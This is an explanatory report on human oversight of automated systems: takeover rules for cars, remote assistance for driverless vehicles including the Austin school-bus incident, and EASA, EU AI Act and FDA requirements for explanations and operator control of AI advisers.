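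Other proposals go further than Regulation 157. They would require the driver to respond appropriately before the car hands over control, and to be in a position to operate the controls instead of having to touch the wheel. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle was becoming unsafe. This would briefly turn traded control into shared control, so the driver would need to feel or see how much the car was still contributing.

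If the user was not suitably engaged when time ran out, the car would end the handover and bring itself to a safe stop. If the user had started the handover, the car could instead continue driving as before. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why. This requirement would be useful, but it covers only failed handovers, not the reason for the original request.

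Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month objection period, although UN News had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at once. Any country can still decline to apply it. A new working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December to begin work on amendments, with drafts due by January 2029.

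A parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, serves countries that use a different UN agreement, including the United States. It also covers interaction with users, but it has no direct effect on carmakers. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on how cars communicate with people. It is taking comments until at least July 2027.

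## How remote operators advise driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to answer a takeover request, so it contacts a person in an operations centre when it can't determine how to proceed. That person is usually a remote assistant, who only advises the vehicle, rather than a remote driver.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can't drive a truck remotely, and five other companies gave similar answers. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it has never used remote driving, but a specially trained agent can make a car that has stopped on a fast road move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with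 the steering at fixed angles. By February, Waymo had done this only in training.

Remote driving needs continuous live video, whereas an operator's answer, such as "the left lane is closed", usually stays true for a while. Such an answer is also easier to interpret than the joystick movements from which assistive robots infer a goal.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's cars request help. In its example, a car approaches roadworks and can't determine which lane is closed because the cones are oddly arranged.

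When a car sends a request, Waymo's software assigns it to a free agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Comparing the two lets the agent spot objects the car has missed, such as a cone that appears only in the video. The agent can also rewind the video to check whether a light is flashing, since a single frame may catch it while it is dark.

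When traffic cones close a lane, the car can send a remote agent a question about which lane is closed, and the agent answers. In harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. On a narrow street blocked by a truck, for example, an agent might guide the car into a private driveway that the car would normally avoid.

Finally, the car checks the agent's reply against its current surroundings. In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent then becomes available to other cars. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for the agent, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car finds the answer first.

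When a Motional car needs help, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Because the agent sees the plan, they know what their approval will lead to, whereas an agent who only answers a factual question may not know what the car will do with the answer.

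### Approval under German law

Germany's road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires a person to approve some manoeuvres before a driverless vehicle can make them. Its provisions on driverless vehicles took effect in July 2021, according to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), and cover SAE Level 4 vehicles in approved areas.

Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the automated driving. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle has to alert the supervisor when it needs a decision.

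Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid white line that cars may not cross. A driverless car behind it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so the law requires it to stop as safely as possible with its hazard lights on. The car must then propose ways to continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor has to approve a manoeuvre if the data are good enough to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the video is too blurred to show whether there is oncoming traffic, the supervisor has no basis for approving a manoeuvre and the car stays where it is.

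When the vehicle can't handle a situation for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out itself. The vehicle must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

| | Waymo's remote assistance | German technical supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle sends | Usually a question, with video and a 3D view | Proposed manoeuvres, with data for judging them |
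| Can it proceed without a reply? | Yes, if it resolves the question itself | Not if proceeding would break a traffic rule |
| Can it refuse the person's choice? | Yes | Yes, and it must if people would be in danger |
| If the connection fails | It can drive on to find a place to pull over | It must bring itself to a safe stop |

Waymo's remote agents only advise the car, whereas a supervisor in Germany has authority over certain manoeuvres, such as crossing a lane line to pass a stopped van. This makes it clearer who decided to cross the line, but the car can be left waiting behind the van until the supervisor replies, even if the rest of the road is plainly empty.

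### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car that followed bad advice. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus.

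A Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt. About a month earlier, Waymo had announced a software recall covering 3,067 cars. Texas officials had by then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

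Investigators have not yet determined why the agent was wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Both explanations seem unlikely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out after the agent answered, so a short delay would not have hidden them.

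All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. That safeguard works when the vehicle can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist, but it is much weaker when the vehicle has asked a question because it can't resolve the situation on its own.

The car could still treat the reply as evidence instead of as a fact. In an invented example, the car puts the probability of active signals at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After the agent replies "No", Bayes' rule gives

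$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{No})=\frac{0.7\times0.05}{0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.95}\approx0.11$$

An 11% chance of illegally passing a bus that is loading children is too high, so the car should wait or ask again. A "No" from a second agent would reduce the chance to 0.6% if the two agents made mistakes independently, but they might both misread the same unclear image.

It would also help to ask the agent a question that names the action that would follow approval, such as "Pass this bus?", much as a good readback does. The German procedure comes closer to this because the supervisor judges a manoeuvre, although a supervisor who misread the picture could still approve it.

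### Joining without context

The agent in Austin had to judge a scene that the car's sensors had already been tracking. Remote staff usually join partway through, and they see only what the vehicle sends. Motional's agents, for example, cannot access cameras or microphones inside the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but it also means agents can't hear a passenger explain what is happening outside.

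*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser et al., 2025) describes an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. Participants wanted a 360-degree view around the truck and were unsure when the automation could take over again.

Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Participants chose from paths the system offered, placed points for the car to follow, or drew a path by dragging the mouse. They could see 200 metres ahead of each car and had two minutes to handle one to four requests, which all arrived at once. Getting one car through without zooming out took at least three inputs with the offered paths, seven with points and ten with drawing.

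Participants preferred the offered paths and found them the most usable, though satisfaction was lower. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw. Cars waited longer for instructions when there were more simultaneous requests, and in this simulation a car left waiting could cause a traffic jam behind it.

The experiment supports giving remote operators candidate actions to choose from, but it doesn't show that they understood the scene better, because Colley and colleagues used logged behaviour and had no dedicated measure of situation awareness. They also left out transmission delay. The cars avoided collisions but did not check whether a chosen path led out of the roadworks.

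### Delay

Companies gave Markey's office these figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
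| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, according to research cited by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. No US federal standard limits delay in remote assistance.

The office treats Waymo's longer delay abroad as a serious risk, but for remote assistance the extra tenth of a second matters little compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and reply. If that takes ten seconds, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 140 metres, and the answer may describe a place the car has already passed. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, a sensible precaution for any company whose cars keep moving while they wait for a reply.

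Remote operators should also know how delayed their video is. In a simulator experiment described in *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), people who noticed a change in delay without being told about it seemed more frustrated, although the researchers judged participants' performance good enough.

### Dozens of cars per person

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports that Coventry University researchers found one person could supervise five vehicles without being overwhelmed. The figures are hard to compare because the Coventry participants had to watch for trouble, while Waymo's agents wait for a car to contact them.

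Waymo's approach works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. If a power cut darkened the traffic lights across a city and 1,000 cars requested help together, 70 agents taking 20 seconds per request would need about five minutes to answer them all. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that would identify the vehicles most likely to need attention and summarise what each plans to do, so operators could deal with the most urgent ones first.

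A power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, which added to the congestion. Waymo told California regulators that its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Cars also drive autonomously when they follow a remote agent's advice, so this figure doesn't show how many were waiting for a reply.

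Some situations need a person at the car. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin, a police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off a Waymo car's automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Remote staff can still help after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

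### What the companies have not disclosed

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their vehicles get remote help. Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios and detailed incident logs. It says it measures whether agents' answers are correct, but none of the seven letters gives an error rate. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These shares show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether the cars ask for help less often.

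Waymo's staffing figures set a rough upper limit on the time its remote agents spend per ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February. That allows at most about 106 seconds per ride on average, even if the agents were never idle. The actual average is probably much lower, because a service that has to answer within seconds needs spare staff.

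Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars sometimes send requests even when they could proceed confidently, and often find the answer before an operator replies. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to measuring the share of replies that changed what a car did, which Markey also asked for, or the share that were wrong. In Germany, the vehicle's owner must record the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle and the transmission delay, and give these records to the authorities when they need them for oversight.

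## What regulators require of explanations and input handling

German law specifies when a remote supervisor may approve a manoeuvre, and UN vehicle regulations set forces and times for overrides and takeover requests. Europe has no comparable binding rules yet for AI that advises a pilot or an air traffic controller. It has an older flight-deck rule, a general law on artificial intelligence, and several documents from EASA at different stages:

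| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| CS 25.1302, flight-deck equipment | In use; binding on a new airliner design once EASA makes it part of that design's certification requirements |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
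| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law, but it reaches aviation only through aviation rules |

Guidance can still affect a company before any law does, because EASA may apply parts of the 2024 concept paper to an individual certification project. It would do so through a document that records how the company will handle an issue the existing rules don't cover.

### Objectives for explanations

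Ten objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper, EXP-10 to EXP-19, deal with explanations for operators. For many of them, EASA suggests a "means of compliance", a way for the applicant (the company seeking approval) to meet the objective.

The applicant first identifies which of the system's outputs need explaining (EXP-10). Explanations must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA defines a relevant explanation as one that lets the operator judge whether a decision or action is appropriate, so an explanation that only makes the operator feel confident would not meet this requirement. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the weight it gave each factor, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. Sources matter because two pilots may have conflicting weather reports.

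Under EXP-13, the applicant sets an explanation's level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the operator's trust in the system. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation. That is probably true, but it would be a poor reason to give them less detail, because the experiments described earlier suggest that people check less when an adviser is usually right. A trusting pilot may therefore most need a visible clue to a mistake. If the system lets operators customise explanations, they should be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14).

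The applicant also decides when an explanation appears (EXP-15) and must let the operator ask for more (EXP-16). Some explanation can happen in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability" because pilots later use it to interpret the system's behaviour. During a flight, the timing depends on the consequences. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards.

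EASA's EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. Validity is one of the five attributes EASA lists for a good explanation, along with understandability, relevance, level of detail and timeliness, and it is the only one for which EASA suggests no means of compliance. EASA also doesn't specify whether a valid explanation must describe the world correctly, reflect the system's computation faithfully, or both.

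The last two objectives concern the system's limits. Training must cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside those it was designed for (EXP-18). The operator must also be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to respond (EXP-19).

### Objectives for the operator's side

Another 25 objectives, HF-01 to HF-25, mostly concern what the system does with information from the operator. A system that collaborates with a pilot should keep its own representation of the situation (HF-01) and share it (HF-03). It should also change that representation when the pilot asks. For example, a pilot could add the sick passenger and expect the system to take the illness into account.

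Under EASA's HF-05, a system that finds a better plan than the operator's should propose that plan and give reasons. It must also be able to "process and act upon a proposal rejection from the end user". In abnormal situations, such as a hydraulic failure, it must process and act upon the operator's arguments too (HF-06). EASA does not specify what acting on a rejection involves. If the pilot rejects airport A in favour of B, the assistant could ask why, offer a third airport or start planning the landing at B. All of these seem acceptable, but proposing A again without new information does not.

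HF-07 is harder to meet. It requires the system to detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, then alert and help. EASA sensibly defines a poor decision by what the person knew at the time, but the assistant can't apply that definition if the operator learned a crucial fact over an intercom it can't hear. EASA also suggests treating stress in the operator's voice as a sign of a hurried decision, but a pilot with failing brakes will sound stressed whether the decision is good or bad.

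For speech, the system should acknowledge its interpretation of the operator's intent (HF-10) in a way that makes misinterpretations easy to spot. This supports reading back the interpretation rather than the operator's words. The system should also detect when the operator has misunderstood it (HF-11 and HF-12). Signs include an unexpected control input, several similar requests in quick succession, and a correction soon after an action. The system can then rephrase the message, ask a question or use a display instead (HF-13). It shouldn't talk over other conversations (HF-14), and it should explain its limitations (HF-15), because a humanlike voice can lead people to expect too much.

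Operators must be able to switch speech off (HF-21), and the system must then give them its information some other way. If a conversation is going badly, the system should be able to move from free speech to fixed phrases like those used in air traffic control (HF-23). However, EASA comments on HF-21 that fixed phrases are no alternative when noise or a stressed voice is the problem, so an applicant would need to find out why the conversation is failing before choosing a remedy.

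A gesture-control system can respond to a movement that wasn't meant as a command, just as a car can when a driver's knee presses against the steering wheel. In one of EASA's examples, a finger pointing up could mean "climb", but a pilot might also point up while telling a colleague about a cloud. EASA requires the system to ignore unintended gestures (HF-18), recognise intended ones (HF-19) and acknowledge them (HF-20), but sets no limit on how often it may fail to do so.

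EASA developed these 25 objectives for Level 2 systems. For Level 1B, which includes the diversion assistant, the new guidance is mainly about explanations. On that reading, the assistant must explain its recommendation, but nothing requires it to respond sensibly if the pilot rejects it. This is a gap, because pilots can reject advice at either level.

### The flight-deck rule that already exists

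CS 25.1302, part of EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes since 2007, applies to equipment that the crew use from their seats. Paragraph (a) requires that the crew have the controls and information they need for their tasks. Paragraph (b) requires these to be clear, precise enough for the task and usable at the speed the task demands. The crew must also be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.

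Paragraph (c) requires that the equipment behave predictably and unambiguously and that the crew be able to intervene. Paragraph (d) requires the equipment, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage errors that people acting in good faith can reasonably be expected to make. This requirement does not cover errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

For the diversion assistant, paragraph (b) would cover an unreadable list of airports, and paragraph (c) would cover a ranking that changed for no apparent reason. Paragraph (d) would cover a pilot selecting B by mistake, which the display should make easy to notice and undo. The rule doesn't expressly require the assistant to give a reason for ranking A first. EASA accepts CS 25.1302 as a starting framework for Level 1 systems, and EXP-11 repeats its phrase "clear and unambiguous".

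Helicopters have an equivalent rule, but EASA notes that the European regulation on air traffic services contains no human-factors requirements for equipment design. A safety assessment must still consider how a new system affects its users, but this duty is less specific. Designers of a tower display like the one at Alicante therefore have less regulatory guidance than designers of a cockpit display.

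### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is its first step from guidance to regulation. EASA says the notice is meant to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 for later.

The main difference between the concept paper and the proposal is that the paper gives applicants objectives to explore, while the proposal would create a common set of requirements that later rules could apply throughout aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it would at first limit how safety-critical these systems can be, and would not let them keep learning while in service. Organisations would have to define their own measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations from them.

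EASA is also moving overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. It fits better there, because the experiments treat overreliance as something a display can increase or reduce.

The proposal can't by itself change what a cockpit or tower must contain. A second proposal will link the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Under EASA's terms of reference, the work may amend regulations on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others, along with all related certification specifications. When AVweb reported on the process in September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal.

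Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is a separate document and remains guidance. EASA has added Level 3 systems and further AI techniques to it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes two new kinds of oversight: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate automated system does the monitoring.

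### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which in aviation would usually be the airline, not the pilot. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. An airline could therefore receive thorough instructions while its pilots see only a recommendation, with no explanation.

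Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is running. The design must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

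The second item is unusual for a law on product design because it names a human bias. Being aware of the bias may not reduce it much. Participants in several of the experiments described earlier knew that their adviser was sometimes wrong and still accepted much of its wrong advice.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft. Most of the Act's requirements do not cover products under aviation law. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI that serves as a safety component. As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covers rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA says the Act must be applied consistently with aviation's own safety rules and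 certification.

Because of this indirect route, the requirements will apply to a diversion assistant only when the new aviation rules take effect, and EASA is still writing them. Articles 13 and 14 themselves were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

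"Take into account" also leaves more freedom than "comply with", which could matter for delegated oversight. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA intends delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14, but that article requires oversight by "natural persons", and an automated monitor is not a natural person. EASA could argue that aviation rules may provide the same protection by other means. It would be more straightforward to present delegated oversight as a departure from Article 14 and justify it with evidence.

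### The US rule for clinical software

US law makes a usable explanation a condition for avoiding regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
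2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

If software fails a criterion, the FDA can generally regulate it as a device, but the failure doesn't make the software illegal. The X-ray model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would fail the first criterion no matter how good its explanations were.

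The FDA interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. For the fourth criterion, it recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs, logic and underlying data, along with the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient and pointing out missing or unexpected data. This last recommendation would also suit a cockpit, where a message such as "No information on passengers' health" would show the pilot what the ranking of airports leaves out.

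Urgency counts against exempting software from FDA oversight, because a clinician who has seconds to act can't review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA's approach is stricter here than EASA's, which allows the explanation to come after a time-critical action. But the FDA is deciding whether software can go without its oversight, while EASA would still examine a system whose explanations come late.

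The 2026 revision relaxed the treatment of single recommendations. The FDA had earlier read the law as exempting software from device requirements only if it offers a choice of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce those requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That is reasonable, since adding bad options to a list wouldn't help a clinician check the good one. But if the software's developer decides which options are inappropriate, the clinician may never learn of an exclusion they would have questioned.

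### Evidence for a diversion assistant

Several companies are developing cockpit decision aids. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, was among ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries to a competition in September 2026. AVweb reports that it helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company says that crews can trace its reasoning. To support a claim like that under the concept paper, an applicant would need evidence for each attribute. For the hypothetical assistant that recommends A, it might look like this:

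| Attribute | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Clarity (EXP-11) | Pilots in a simulator read the reason for choosing A, then say in their own words what is wrong with B |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Pilots receive right and wrong recommendations, and the applicant counts how many of each they accept |
| Level of detail (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Crews handle the same failure with ten minutes to decide and with one, using short and long explanations |
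| Timing (EXP-15) | Recordings show whether the warning about B's runway appears before pilots commit to B |
| On request (EXP-16) | Pilots find the comparison with B and the source of the runway data while flying |
| Validity (EXP-17) | Software changes each factor named in an explanation and checks that the ranking responds as the explanation implies |
| Limits (EXP-18, EXP-19) | The applicant removes the brake data and checks that pilots notice the warning and follow their training |

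The test of relevance must include some wrong recommendations. If the assistant were right in every trial, a pilot who accepted everything would score 100%, and the applicant couldn't tell whether the explanations help people catch mistakes.

Validity is the cheapest attribute to test in large numbers, because the test doesn't need pilots. Suppose the applicant runs $n$ randomly chosen scenarios and every explanation passes. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of explanations fail, the applicant needs

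$$(1-0.01)^n\le 0.05$$

which takes 299 scenarios. A computer could run them in an afternoon.

Tests with people provide much weaker evidence for the same effort. NASA tested its landing planner with five crews. If all five crews in a test of that size understood the explanation, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the same level of confidence. Showing a rate above 90% would take 29 crews with no failures. It is therefore odd that validity, the easiest attribute to measure, is the only one for which EASA suggests no method.

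### Pass marks

None of the explainability objectives or HF-01 to HF-25 has a numerical pass mark. An inspector can check a few of them with a yes or no, such as whether the pilot can request more detail (EXP-16) or switch speech off (HF-21). The stop function in Article 14 and the list of contents for the instructions in Article 13 can be checked the same way. But someone has to judge how much is enough to satisfy words such as "clear", "relevant", "sufficiently transparent" and "independently review", and CS 25.1302 also relies on judgement. By contrast, an inspector can measure whether overriding a car's steering takes more than 50 newtons.

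EXP-12 sets no pass mark, so some results are hard to interpret. In the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, a fuller display helped people accept correct recommendations but hardly helped them reject wrong ones. An applicant with these results could report that the explanation helped people use the advice, and a regulator could reply that people still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

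Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed numerical limits. A controller with ten seconds and a crew with ten minutes need different explanations, so a single limit on reading time or word count would suit only one of them. EASA's material on CS 25.1302 also recognises that nobody can reliably predict the probability of a crew error, which makes it hard to set a limit as engineers do for component failures. People can also evade numerical requirements, as when drivers tap the wheel to satisfy a sensor. EASA told Halldale that a proportionate framework lets low-risk uses advance faster while keeping stronger oversight for critical ones.

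The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is more wary. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or trace how they make decisions. Flexibility also lets an applicant choose the scenarios, the measure and the threshold, and then report success. Two companies could submit similar evidence and get different answers, and an airline could not compare their products.

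Regulators could use the same test method for every system and let the passing threshold depend on the harm a mistake would do. They could require applicants to declare the threshold before the trials, include wrong recommendations in the trials, report both kinds of error, and test explanations against the computation behind them. An assistant that suggests radio frequencies could then pass with results that would be unacceptable for one that chooses where to land an aircraft with weak brakes.
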